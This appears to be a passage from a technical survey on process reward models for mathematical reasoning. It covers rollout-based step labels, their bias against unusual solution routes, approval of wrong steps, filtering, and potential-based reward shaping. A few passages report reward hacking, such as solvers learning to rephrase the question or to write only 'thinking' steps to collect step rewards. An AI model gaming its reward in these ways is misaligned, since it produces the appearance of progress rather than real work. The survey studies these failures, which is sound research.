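where c is the soft estimate for the step and s is the share of attempts in which the completer solves the problem from scratch. If it solves a problem one time in eight and also succeeds in one of eight rollouts from a given step, the corrected label is 1, as it should be for a step that did no harm. But the correction is for hard problems, not for unusual routes. A completer that solves the quartic 60% of the time by factorising, and 25% of the time after the fourth difference, still produces a label of only 0.42. A count of zero remains zero.

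Ding and colleagues apply the correction only to steps near the apparent error or after it, and they don't use rollouts on solutions that reach the correct answer. If the model usually solves the problem, they accept every step of such a solution as correct. This helps unusual solutions that succeed, because each step no longer has to be tested with eight rollouts, but it equally helps solutions that reach the answer by luck. One of their reward models reached an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, slightly above the 56.5 of the model that Zhang and colleagues trained on human labels. F1 doesn't measure how much of this result came from sparing unusual steps.

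### From the reference's route to the completer's

A similarity label penalises the fourth difference whenever the reference factorises, whether the problem is easy or hard. Rollouts should remove most of that penalty on problems the completer solves reliably, because the completer can either finish the unusual route or return to its own.

On harder problems, rollout labels favor steps the completer can continue from, instead of steps that match a reference solution. The two preferences overlap because completers learn from worked solutions. But unlike a fixed reference, a completer can also give a high label to a step that no reference contains, if it can finish the problem from there, and a different completer may succeed where this one fails.

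The strength of the remaining preference depends on the source of the solution. When the same model acts as solver and completer, it may well be able to continue even its rarest steps, since it was able to write them. The risk of marking down a sound but unusual step is greater when a small completer labels the work of a much better solver, because the completer is least likely to be able to finish that solver's most original steps.

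## When do rollouts approve a wrong step, and can this be prevented?

If a solver simply asserts that the quartic's fourth root is 4, rollouts cannot reveal the error, because p(0) + p(4) is 24 whatever the fourth root is. A rollout counts as a success if it ends at the right answer, whatever it does with the step. A completer that doesn't know finite differences can therefore ignore the fourth-difference identity and factorise instead, which saves a sound step from a bad label, but it can ignore a false step just as easily, and the false step is then approved.

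### How a wrong step gets a good label

Sometimes the completer corrects the error. After the slip that puts (x + 3) in place of (x − 3), a rollout can reach 24 by valid algebra only if it fixes the sign, which a good completer will often do. The completer may also ignore the error. For example, a solver's remark that p(x) is positive for every x is false, since p(1) = 0, but the calculation never uses it. With the asserted root, the completer can build on it and still be right.

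Rollouts can also approve a wrong step by luck. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a completer that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time. At least one of eight guesses is right 90% of the time, so the hard estimate would approve almost any step on such a question.

Extra rollouts don't help, because they also make the hard estimate more likely to approve wrong steps. If the completer repairs a wrong step in one rollout out of ten, the hard estimate approves that step 34% of the time with four rollouts and 99.9% with 64. This fits the drop in accuracy that Wang and colleagues found beyond four rollouts. No number of rollouts can separate a sound step from a wrong step with the same value, because both are always equally likely to be approved.

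Requiring more successful rollouts doesn't help either. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one success in eight to seven in eight, and their reward models got worse at both choosing answers and finding errors as the threshold rose. A stricter threshold rejects more of the sound steps that the completer often fails to complete correctly, but it still accepts the asserted root, since all eight of its rollouts succeed.

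### Right answers with flawed working

Zhang and colleagues took a random sample of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solutions with correct answers and checked the working by hand. A substantial share contained an error, and the share grew with problem difficulty. ProcessBench shows the same tendency. On OlympiadBench, its annotators found an error in 161 of the 500 solutions with correct answers, or 32%.

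Rollouts are bad at catching wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer, because such a solution is a successful continuation of each of its prefixes. If the same model writes both the solution and the rollouts, every prefix has some chance of leading to the right answer, so with enough rollouts the hard estimate will approve every step. After the last step, nothing remains to be continued, so the label depends only on whether the answer is right.

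Zhang and colleagues tested how often reward models locate the first error in ProcessBench solutions of this kind. The table gives percentages for the three harder parts of the benchmark and omits the GSM8K part, which has only seven such solutions.

| Reward model | Training labels | MATH (94 solutions) | OlympiadBench (161) | Omni-MATH (259) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, released model | rollouts | 12.8 | 13.7 | 14.7 |
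| Qwen model trained on Math-Shepherd data | rollouts | 9.6 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K | people | 50.0 | 31.7 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | rollouts filtered by a judge | 68.1 | 48.4 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | rollouts filtered by a judge | 76.6 | 62.7 | 64.5 |

Apart from the two filtered models, all nine open models in the test averaged below 40%. Several, including the released Math-Shepherd model, also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these models seem to have graded the answer more than the working.

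In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each step in 1,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off. Of the 388 solutions with correct answers, half contained at least one wrong step. In those solutions, 350 of the 1,928 steps (18.2%) were wrong.

This result suggests how much wrong working can precede a right answer, where rollouts are likely to miss it. It is not an error rate for rollout labels, because the study examined rewards that give every step of a solution the same score and drew no rollouts from individual steps. The judge probably missed some wrong steps too, since it found none in 18 solutions with wrong answers, though a few of those may have been unfinished or badly formatted.

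The remedy in that study is a checklist for each problem. GPT-5 solves the problem several times, compares its correct and failed attempts, and lists standard steps, known pitfalls and optional extras. During training, a judge matches each item to a step and rewards or penalises that step. The trained 8-billion-parameter model got 14 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems right, all with sound working according to the judge. When training used the checklist only to produce one overall score, the model got 12 right, two of them with flawed working. The checklist is only partly neutral between solution methods. It can give a bonus for an alternative solution, but a sound step that matches none of the standard items may receive a smaller reward than one that does.

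### The cost of approving wrong steps

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that wrong approvals do more damage than wrong rejections. Suppose a fraction p of a solver's solutions are correct, and a scorer approves a wrong solution with probability α and rejects a correct one with probability β. The system samples many solutions and picks one that the scorer approves. If β is zero, then as the number of samples grows, the chance that the pick is correct approaches

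p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.2, the chance is 68%, and more sampling cannot raise it. If α is zero, the chance approaches 100% with more sampling for any β below 1, so wrong rejections only increase the number of samples needed.

The two cases are less separate in practice, because real scorers make both kinds of mistake. The limit is then

p(1 − β) / (p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α),

and with β = 0.5 it drops from 68% to 52%. Wrong rejections therefore do lower the ceiling once there are any wrong approvals. The argument also ignores which correct solutions survive. A scorer that rejected every unusual solution could still reach 100% by picking ordinary ones, and if the same scorer supplied rewards in reinforcement learning, it would teach the solver to give up unusual methods.

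*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* proposes PRISM, a training method that learns from pairs of steps that follow the same prefix, one good and one bad. Training Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with PRISM reduced the share of wrong steps it approved on PRMBench from 69.3% to 47.1%, but raised the share of correct steps it rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%.

PRISM is not path-agnostic, because it makes most of its bad examples by placing a later step from the same solution too early. PRISM acknowledges that such a step may be true, but the reward model learns to score it lower because the solution has not reached that point. A solver that takes a legitimate shortcut could therefore lose reward.

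### Errors that rollouts find too late

Ding and colleagues compared rollout labels with human labels on ProcessBench. The rollout labels often placed errors too late or missed them, and also placed them too early on problems the completer rarely solved. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the completer, the late labels were concentrated in problems it usually solved, apparently because it was good at repairing other solvers' mistakes. With the weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the late labels were spread more evenly.

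A strong completer therefore adds its own kind of noise to the labels. It recovers from the first error and perhaps the next, so the label turns to 0 only when there are too many errors to correct. On problems that the completers usually solved, the first step labeled 0 tended to come shortly after the true first error.

SCAN draws rollouts only for failed solutions to problems that the completer solves fairly often. Its correction for the completer's general success rate lowers the labels of the two steps just before the apparent error. Suppose the completer solves a problem 80% of the time from scratch, and its rollouts from five successive steps succeed 7, 6, 4, 1 and 0 times out of eight. The hard estimate approves the first four steps. SCAN leaves the first two at 1, but divides the success rates of the next two by 0.8, which gives 0.63 and 0.16. The fifth stays at 0. If the real error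 was in the fourth step and one rollout happened to repair it, 0.16 is a much more accurate label than 1. But the third step, which may be sound, also drops to 0.63.

On ProcessBench, this process reduced the share of noisy data from 56.2% to 19.1% with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 51.8% to 29.4% with Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The stronger completer started with less noise but ended with more. This would make sense if errors that the completer repairs are harder to filter out than its failures on difficult problems.

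SCAN doesn't address the asserted root because it doesn't check solutions with correct final answers step by step. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that errors in these solutions go undetected. In a hand-checked sample, their reward model caught 15 of 20 calculation errors, but only 9 of 20 logical errors and 10 of 20 conceptual errors.

The method is path-agnostic in that it uses no reference solution. But its labels still depend on what the completer can finish, so a sound but unusual step just before the point where the completer starts to fail will get a lower label. Even the SCAN reward model with the larger training set passed only 47.8% of the correct OlympiadBench solutions, so it still often rejects correct solutions to difficult problems.

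### Discounting rollouts that correct the step

Xie and colleagues, who object to labels that vary with the completer, deal with repaired errors more directly in their noise-aware training. They start with 128,000 solutions, about a million steps, and draw eight rollouts from each step. A judge model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, then checks whether each rollout that reached the right answer did so by explicitly revising or negating the step being labelled. If so, the rollout counts as a failure for that step. The hard estimate uses the corrected counts.

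For example, if a rollout that starts from the sign error corrects the factor and reaches 24, the judge does not count it as a success. If each of the other seven rollouts either fails or also makes the correction, the step with the error is labeled 0.

The next stage is meant to reduce the remaining label noise during training. Xie and colleagues train a reward model on the corrected labels and use it to score all the steps in the training data again. Where the score differs from the current label by more than a threshold, the score replaces the label. For example, a step labeled 0 that the model scores 0.85 gets a new label of 0.85. They then train again on the revised labels, and repeat the process three times with thresholds of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

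Both stages raised the average F1 on ProcessBench, from 30.4 with ordinary rollout labels to 44.3 with the judge's corrections and 57.4 after retraining. The separate columns in the paper imply about 47 rather than 44.3, which doesn't change the order.

| Labels | GSM8K: errors found | GSM8K: correct passed | OlympiadBench: errors found | OlympiadBench: correct passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollouts | 33.2 | 92.7 | 12.6 | 60.1 |
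| With the judge's corrections | 55.6 | 94.5 | 22.5 | 61.2 |
| After retraining | 65.5 | 95.1 | 35.8 | 60.5 |

Xie and colleagues intended the retraining mainly to recover sound steps that rollouts had wrongly marked down. There is little sign that it did so on OlympiadBench, where the share of errors found nearly tripled but the share of correct solutions accepted hardly changed. On Omni-MATH, however, the share of correct solutions accepted rose from 54.6% to 61.9%.

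One of their examples asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution divides by 3 and 7, treats the remaining factor, 481, as prime, and answers 484. But 481 is 13 × 37, so the correct sum is 40. The reward model trained on ordinary rollout labels gave the false step a score of 88.9 out of 100. The judge's corrections lowered the score to 42.6, and retraining lowered it to 35.8.

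The judge checks for explicit corrections, so it misses rollouts that ignore a false remark or build on the asserted root. It may also penalise steps that are unusual but sound. A completer that can't continue from the fourth difference may write that this approach is not working and start again by factorising. If the judge classifies this as a rejection of the step, it discards a success that would have kept the step from being labelled wrong. In the invented example from the last section, the completer succeeded 9% of the time by staying on the unusual route and 6% by abandoning it. If the judge discards the second group, the chance that all eight rollouts count as failures rises from 27% to 47%.

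Retraining makes the labels even less path-agnostic. It replaces a label when the reward model's score differs sharply from it, on the assumption that the label is probably wrong. That is reasonable for common kinds of step, but for a kind the model has rarely seen, the score is more likely to be wrong than the label, and a mistaken low score would overwrite a good label.

### Keeping only solutions on which a judge agrees

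Zhang and colleagues introduced consensus filtering, which discards doubtful solutions and leaves the rollout labels on the rest unchanged. A language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, judges each solution step by step. A solution stays in the training set only if the judge's labels and the rollout labels put the first error at the same step, or if neither set marks an error. Zhang and colleagues applied this to 860,000 solutions and kept about 40%. A reward model trained on the kept solutions found errors about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on the full set with rollout labels.

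They filtered about 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million to train the reward models they released. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered rollout labels, from data built in the same way, found 13.2% of the errors on OlympiadBench and passed 28.0% of the correct solutions. The released model of that size found 55.7% and passed 85.5%. So the filter improved error detection without making the model reject more correct solutions.

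When the rollouts approve the asserted root but a competent judge objects, the solution is dropped from the training set, so the reward model never trains on it as an example of an error. The model has to learn about unsupported assertions from failed solutions, or from cases where the rollouts happened to fail at the right place. This may partly explain why the released models still miss many errors in solutions with right answers.

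The filter may also discard unusual solutions. It keeps a correct solution with the right label only if the completer can finish from every step and the judge accepts every step. Suppose a correct solution contains one unusual step, with a 27% chance that all eight rollouts from it fail and a 20% chance that the judge wrongly rejects it. If these errors are independent and the other steps cause none, the filter keeps the solution with the right label 58% of the time, keeps it with a wrong label 5% of the time, and discards it 36% of the time.

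Among the unusual solutions that are kept, 8% of the labels are wrong, down from 27%. But fewer of these solutions remain, so the reward model may become less familiar with unusual methods. If the judge and the completer learned from similar material, they will tend to misjudge the same steps, and more of the false labels will remain. Nobody seems to have looked at what the discarded 60% contained. Most of it was probably ordinary, since unusual methods alone can't easily explain a loss that large.

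Consensus filtering uses no reference solution, so it is formally path-agnostic, but a route now has to be within reach of two models instead of one. A much better judge might make the rollouts unnecessary. When Zhang and colleagues asked o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model from OpenAI, to check solutions on OlympiadBench, it found 80.2% of the errors and passed 95.6% of the correct solutions. Running such a judge on millions of solutions is expensive, which is one reason to train a smaller reward model.

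### Two scores instead of one

All these repairs try to make a single label mean soundness. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, keep soundness and prospects apart. Their model, BiRM, has two outputs. One learns from the verdicts of a judge, DeepSeek-V3, on whether each step is correct, and the other learns from rollouts how likely the solution is to succeed. To compare partial solutions, BiRM adds them up:

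f = g + βh,

where g combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, h is the predicted chance of success, and β is a weight. The idea comes from A*, a classic search algorithm that adds the cost of the route so far to an estimate of the cost still to come.

Suppose BiRM gives the fourth difference g = 0.9 and h = 0.25, because the judge scores the identity as correct but the completer often fails to use it. The asserted root gets g = 0.1 and h = 1. With β = 0.5, the fourth difference scores higher, 1.03 to 0.60. With β = 2, the asserted root scores higher, 2.10 to 1.40. Adding the scores lets good prospects make up for bad reasoning if the weight is high enough. Multiplying them, as Wu and colleagues do in DuaShepherd, gives 0.23 for the fourth difference and 0.10 for the asserted root, so a step can't score well if either value is near zero.

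With Qwen2.5-7B, BiRM averaged 68.3% accuracy when choosing from large sets of solutions to problems in three mathematics collections. An ordinary process reward model and one trained on rollout labels both averaged 66.3%. When the number of solutions per MATH problem increased from 128 to 512, the ordinary model's accuracy fell from 60.3% to 58.4%, while BiRM's rose from 62.4% to 63.4%. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to correct solutions that the ordinary model scored too low. Wrong solutions that it scored too high would have the same effect, and a larger set is more likely to contain one.

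These tests grade final answers, so they don't show whether BiRM would rank the fourth difference above the asserted root. Chen and colleagues also tested error detection on PRMBench, where the correctness model did better on early steps, the success model did better on later ones, and BiRM beat both throughout. Neither output uses a reference solution, so BiRM is as neutral between solution paths as the judge and the completer behind it. Unlike a filter, which would have deleted the solution, BiRM lets someone see when the two scores disagree.

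### Checking each deduction with a solver

In some domains, a program can check whether a reasoning step is sound without relying on a model to grade it. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for logic puzzles with Z3, a solver that determines whether a set of formal constraints can all hold at once. In the paper's method, SPRING, a language model translates the puzzle's clues into constraints, then writes each reasoning step both in ordinary language and as a formal statement.

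Let Γ be the clues and fixed rules of the puzzle, and let z be the new statement. The step is valid if Γ and z can hold together but Γ and "not z" cannot, so z must be true. It is contradictory if it cannot hold together with Γ and the earlier accepted steps. A valid step is also novel if it neither restates a clue nor already follows from the fixed rules and the earlier steps. Without the novelty condition, a model could collect rewards by repeating itself.

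In the quartic example, such a check would reject the step that asserts the root. The premises are compatible with both r = 4 and r ≠ 4, so the step is not valid. This verdict does not depend on how the rest of the solution turns out or on how similar the step is to anything else.

However, the reward in SPRING is less strict than the check. A solution earns credit for a correct answer, for novel steps and for consistency between its steps and its answer, and loses credit for contradictions. The asserted root would earn no credit for novelty, but it would incur no direct penalty because it contradicts nothing.

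The fourth-difference identity holds for every monic quartic, whatever its roots. If the fixed rules include the fact that p is a monic quartic, SPRING would therefore class the identity as a tautology and give it no credit, although it is the key idea of the solution. Only the next line, which uses the roots to get p(0) + p(4) = 24, would count as novel. The solver's validity check is completely path-agnostic, but the novelty check is less so because it depends on which facts the solver already has and on the order of the steps.

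Ali and colleagues trained four models and tested them on three sets of puzzles. SPRING outperformed answer-based rewards for every model on every set. On ZebraLogic, where the task is to work out who owns what from a list of clues, Qwen3-4B-Thinking solved 73.7% of the puzzles with SPRING and 67.3% with the best answer-based reward. Without the credit for novelty, it solved 61.4% and wrote longer solutions.

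Z3 checks the steps against the model's own translation of the clues, so it can miss errors in that translation. In the puzzles that the SPRING-trained model got wrong, 99% of the steps Z3 could read still passed this check. The model had presumably either reasoned correctly from a misread clue or stopped too early. Most competition mathematics, and nearly all reasoning in ordinary language, would also be much harder to translate than a puzzle with a fixed list of people and houses.

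## Should a step be credited with the chance of success or with the change in that chance?

Most of the rollout labels discussed so far estimate value, the completer's chance of success from the whole prefix, so a useless step after a strong opening still gets a high label. The alternative is to label a step with its advantage, the change in value that it brings about. If V₀ is the value of the problem alone and Vₜ is the value after step t, the advantage of step t is

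Aₜ = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁.

Suppose a completer solves the quartic 60% of the time from scratch, usually by factorising. A solver opens with the fourth-difference identity, which this completer seldom knows how to use, so the value drops from 0.6 to 0.2. The solver then points out that the three middle terms vanish, which raises the value to 0.7. Finally, the solver states that p(0) + p(4) = 24, which is correct, so the value is 1.0. The advantages of the three steps are therefore −0.4, +0.5 and +0.3.

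The advantages add up to 0.4, which is the outcome (1) minus the starting value (0.6). The unusual step loses 0.4, but the two steps after it together gain 0.8. A conventional solution with values of 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after its three steps has advantages of +0.1, +0.2 and +0.1, which also add up to 0.4.

### Why the total depends only on the answer

The same thing happens in a solution with any number of steps T:

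(V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (V_T − V_{T−1}) = V_T − V₀.

When the changes in value are added up over a solution, every value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The final value V_T is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and V₀ is the same for every solution to the problem. Every correct solution therefore totals 1 − V₀, and every wrong one −V₀, however badly the completer underrates an unusual step along the way. Noise in the rollouts cancels too, as long as neighbouring steps use the same estimate of the value between them.

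Stating without justification that the fourth root is 4 raises the value from 0.6 to 1.0 in one step, so the advantages in that solution also sum to 0.4. Summing advantages protects unusual routes to the right answer, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

The result is a case of potential-based reward shaping, a method from reinforcement learning for giving extra rewards along the way without changing what the learner should ultimately do. Such rewards can go badly wrong. In one early experiment, an agent that earned extra reward for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles and collect the reward repeatedly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known failures of this kind to the form of the extra reward. Their remedy is to choose a function Φ, the potential, that gives each state a number, and to pay

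F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount on future rewards. Whatever the potential, the best policy (the best rule for choosing each next step) stays the same. Ng and colleagues also showed that any other form of extra reward may make a worse policy look best, unless one knows more about the task.

In a written solution, the state is the prefix, γ is normally 1, and the value can serve as the potential. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the potential must be zero when a task ends. The value, however, is 1 after a correct answer. If the potential is set to zero there and the solver also earns the outcome reward, the last step gets V_T − V_{T−1}, which is its advantage. Advantages are therefore the outcome reward with valid shaping already added. Adding them to a separate outcome reward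 with a positive weight α is also safe, since the total becomes (1 + α)V_T − αV₀, which still ranks every correct solution above every wrong one.

A step can still earn a positive reward when it only undoes earlier damage. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that individual moves in a loop may earn positive rewards, but completing the loop can't raise the total. Likewise, a solver gains nothing overall by making a mistake and then correcting it.

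Shaping can still affect how fast a solver learns. Wiewiora (2011) proved that, for several learning algorithms, it has the same effect on the updates as starting with different estimates of how good each action is. Language models learn by other algorithms, but by analogy, a completer's low success rate with finite differences acts like a low starting estimate, which enough successful attempts can overcome.

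### Similarity rewards never pay back the loss

Similarity rewards don't cancel in this way. Suppose the reference solution has three steps, so a perfect copy scores 3. The fourth-difference step scores 0.14, and the two steps after it might score 0.2 and 0.6, for a total of 0.94. If both solutions also get 1 for the right answer, the totals are 4 and 1.94. A solution that copies the reference with a sign slip might score 0.86, 0.7 and 0.5. Its total would be 2.06, higher than that of the correct unusual solution, even though its answer is wrong. In *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, each exercise covers a single step, so no later step can make up for the loss.

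*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer attempts or delay the ending. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which attempt scores highest.

The protection comes from rewarding changes, though, and doesn't require rollouts. A trainer could use the share of the reference covered so far as a potential, set it to zero at the end, and reward each step only for the change in it. The reference would then affect learning without changing which solutions are best. Rollout labels provide the protection only if the trainer rewards changes in them too.

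### Where the protection fails

The table compares five ways of turning the values into a score for a whole solution. The values are invented.

| Solution | Values after each step | Sum of advantages | Sum of values | Product | Lowest | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences, right answer | 0.2, 0.7, 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.14 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Factorisation, right answer | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.4 | 2.6 | 0.63 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
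| Fourth root asserted, right answer | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Problem restated four times, wrong answer | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | −0.6 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding up raw values ranks the restated problem, with its wrong answer, above the correct solution that uses finite differences. In practice, when Setlur and colleagues used the values of strong models as rewards, the solver learned to produce only rephrasings of the question. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a solver that learned from summed process rewards to write only "thinking" steps and never solve the problem. It proposes giving the lowest rewards most of the weight, so that a solution scores about the same as its worst step. That removes the incentive to pad, but if the scores come from rollouts, it also means that later steps can't make up for a low score on an unusual step.

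*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) gives a small example in which raw values lead to the wrong choice. A solver picks one of two openings and then one of two continuations. After the first opening, the continuations earn 1 and 0; after the second, they earn 2/3 and 1/2. The completer always picks the worse continuation, so the openings have values of 0 and 1/2. Adding the value of the better continuation gives 0 + 1 = 1 for the first opening and 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 for the second. A solver that maximises summed values therefore picks the second opening and earns 2/3 when it could have earned 1. Summing advantages instead gives 1 for the first opening and 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 for the second, which are the true rewards. The first opening is much like an unusual step, because the completer earns nothing after it but a better solver can succeed.

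Ranking solutions by their lowest step score or by the product of their step scores also penalises the whole solution for an early dip. In the table, the wrong answer still comes last because its final value is 0. But a reward model scores new solutions without access to the answer. It might score a wrong factorisation 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, and the solution by finite differences 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The wrong solution then ranks higher by lowest score and by product, and ranks lower only by last score.

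Zhang and colleagues compared these rules for choosing among sampled solutions. For models trained on rollout labels, the last score did significantly better than the product or the minimum, while for models trained on human or judge labels the order was reversed. They explain that a rollout-trained model predicts eventual success, so its last prediction already takes the whole solution into account. Because the predictions depend on one another, multiplying them makes little sense. Their main best-of-eight comparison used the product throughout, which probably lowered the rollout-trained models' results. With the last score, a low score for an unusual opening doesn't count against the solution, but the process reward model then works much like an outcome reward model, which Zhang and colleagues note is a departure from its original purpose.

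The total also offers no protection if training credits each step with its own advantage alone. The unusual step then gets −0.4, and the gains go to its successors. If training instead credits a step with everything from that step onwards, the unusual step gets 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 in a successful solution. How much this helps depends on how often the solver succeeds. If it is the same model as the completer, it fails four times in five after the identity, and each failure gives the step −0.6. The average is then

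0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.4,

exactly the step's own advantage. So the solver will still learn to avoid the step unless it first gets better at finishing. But if it is a better mathematician than the completer and succeeds 90% of the time, the average is +0.3, while crediting the step alone would still give −0.4.

*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) gives a navigation example in which single steps are misleading even with valid shaping. The potential starts at −1, rises towards 0 as the agent gets closer to the goal, and becomes 0 when the episode ends. Halfway there, a step towards the goal earns at most 0.12 in shaping reward, while a step into lava earns 0.5 because it ends the episode. A learner that used only each step's shaping reward would therefore walk into the lava. Attempts that end in lava and attempts that reach the goal earn the same total shaping reward,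 so only the task reward separates them.

Thresholds cause similar problems. If a trainer replaces negative advantages with zero, the solution by finite differences receives 0.8 in credit and the factorisation only 0.4, so the solver is rewarded for lowering its estimated chance of success and then raising it again. If steps are labelled by whether their value reaches 0.5, the unusual step gets a 0, and dropping the steps after it also removes those that bring the value back up to 0.7 and 1.0.

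Recent papers that use shaping limit what they claim for it. *TACO* (2026), a method for training agents to use tools, probes the model before and after a tool call and rewards the change in whether its answer is correct. This reward is a difference in potential, but training rescales rewards within groups of attempts, so the paper uses the shaping theorem to argue for the design and claims no guarantee for the whole procedure. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) likewise treats value-based shaping as an ideal, because its method has no access to the true value.

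### Measuring progress with a second model

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur and colleagues argue that process rewards should be advantages, and that a model other than the solver should supply them. They call this second model the prover. Their reward for a step is

Q + αA,

where Q is the solver's own chance of success after the step, A is the change in the prover's chance, and α is a weight. Reward models that they call process advantage verifiers learn to predict A from rollouts.

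Part of their case concerns beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the most promising. In one of their examples, a step from a strong prefix lowers the chance of success by 0.05, while a step from a weaker prefix raises it by 0.20. Ranking by value alone keeps the first step and drops the second. Adding the advantage makes the search more likely to keep the second, which could help an unusual approach that has begun to work.

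The prover has to differ from the solver because the solver's own advantages add nothing new in reinforcement learning. On average, they push the solver in the same direction as the outcome reward does. Because very weak and very strong provers separate steps poorly, Setlur and colleagues use provers of intermediate strength, which they get by letting the solver make K attempts and counting the best one. If the solver's chance after a step is Q, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability

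1 − (1 − Q)^K,

the same formula as for the expected hard estimate with K rollouts. Take two steps after which the solver succeeds 10% and 30% of the time. With K = 4, the prover's chances are 34% and 76%, so the gap has doubled from 20 points to 42. With K = 32, they are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points.

A theorem in the paper shows that the guaranteed improvement from one small training update grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the solver's possible steps, and shrinks if the prover and the solver rank those steps in opposite ways. The proof assumes exact values and a simplified solver with a separate adjustable probability for every step. It does not require the prover to be the better model. In a toy task where the solver had to produce a hidden sequence of five symbols, provers with a strength setting between 8 and 15 helped a solver that started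 at 5, but weaker and stronger provers did not.

The main experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, trained on MATH. Beam search with the combined reward was 8 to 10% more accurate than sampling whole solutions and choosing among them with an outcome reward model. The reported saving in computation is 1.5 to 5 times in the abstract, but 10 times for the two smaller models and 5 times for the largest in the main results. Best-of-4 provers did better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. For the 27-billion-parameter solver, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the 27-billion-parameter model.

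Reinforcement learning with the combined reward gave over 7% higher accuracy than with outcome rewards alone and reached a given accuracy about six times faster. The smallest model was the best prover for both solvers tested, although both soon surpassed it.

The solvers also explored more, because the combined reward can encourage a step that helped the prover even if the solver then went wrong. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the solver trained on the combined reward found a right answer for over 7% more problems than the one trained on outcomes. From 64 attempts upwards, the outcome-trained solver did worse than the model before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its attempts had become too similar. Beam search using the new reward also solved problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

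This is encouraging for unusual methods, but Setlur and colleagues counted right answers and didn't check how the solutions reached them. Their formula can also penalise an unusual step, because it credits each step with only its own advantage under the prover. In reinforcement learning, the best weight α on that advantage was 3 for the 9-billion-parameter solver and 5 for the smaller one. Suppose the solver succeeds half the time after the fourth-difference identity, but the prover's chance drops by 0.4. With α = 3, the step gets 0.5 − 1.2 = −0.7. A factorisation that leaves the solver with a 60% chance and raises the prover's by 0.1 gets 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. The solver's chances differ by only 0.1, so nearly all of the gap comes from the prover's weakness with finite differences. A prover that was good at the method would instead reward the step, even in failed attempts.

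*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) compared the combined reward with ordinary rollout values as labels for the same 80,000 solutions. The reward model trained on the combined labels averaged an F1 of 36.6 on ProcessBench, against 27.7 with ordinary values. On OlympiadBench, it passed 64.3% of the correct solutions instead of 54.3%, and also found more of the errors. On MATH, however, it passed fewer correct solutions, 68.5% instead of 76.8%, and a measure of how well the scores separate correct from incorrect steps was almost the same for both models (0.757 and 0.759). The combined labels also used a second model and four additional rollouts per step, so the gains can't all be attributed to measuring change.

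### Any completer's advantages will do, in theory

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantages of any policy can serve as process rewards. Let J(π) be the average outcome of a solver π, and let μ be the completer. If the solver's reward for each step is the step's advantage under μ, its average total reward is

J(π) − J(μ).

This is the cancellation from the worked example, averaged over all the solutions a solver might write. J(μ) doesn't depend on the solver, so whichever solver maximises the summed advantages also maximises the outcome, even if μ is very bad at completing solutions.

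This doesn't conflict with the finding that very strong and very weak provers are useless. A perfect prover's advantages are zero until the final answer, which earns 0 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. This is the outcome reward minus 1, so it has the right optimum but doesn't help training reach it.

The exact result needs exact advantages. For learned ones, Jia and colleagues bound the damage. Let H be the number of steps and ε the typical (root-mean-square) error of the learned advantages on the training data. C measures how well those data cover what solvers might do. It is the largest ratio between how often any solver takes a step and how often that step appears in the data. If training gets within δ of the best possible total reward, the resulting solver falls short of the best outcome by at most

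2H√C · ε + δ.

The bound is weakest for unusual steps. If a step appears in one in a thousand training solutions and some solver always takes it, C is at least 1,000, which multiplies the error term by about 32. Even with C = 1, ten steps and an error of 0.05 give a bound of 1, which is uninformative when outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The theorem supports using advantages rather than summed values, but it gives little assurance about a particular reward model.

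Jia and colleagues also show that if a fixed set of recorded attempts covers the relevant steps well enough, learning from final outcomes needs at most polynomially more data, in the number of steps, than learning from step rewards. They conclude that any practical advantage of step rewards probably comes from the limits of current training algorithms.

### Progress scores for agents

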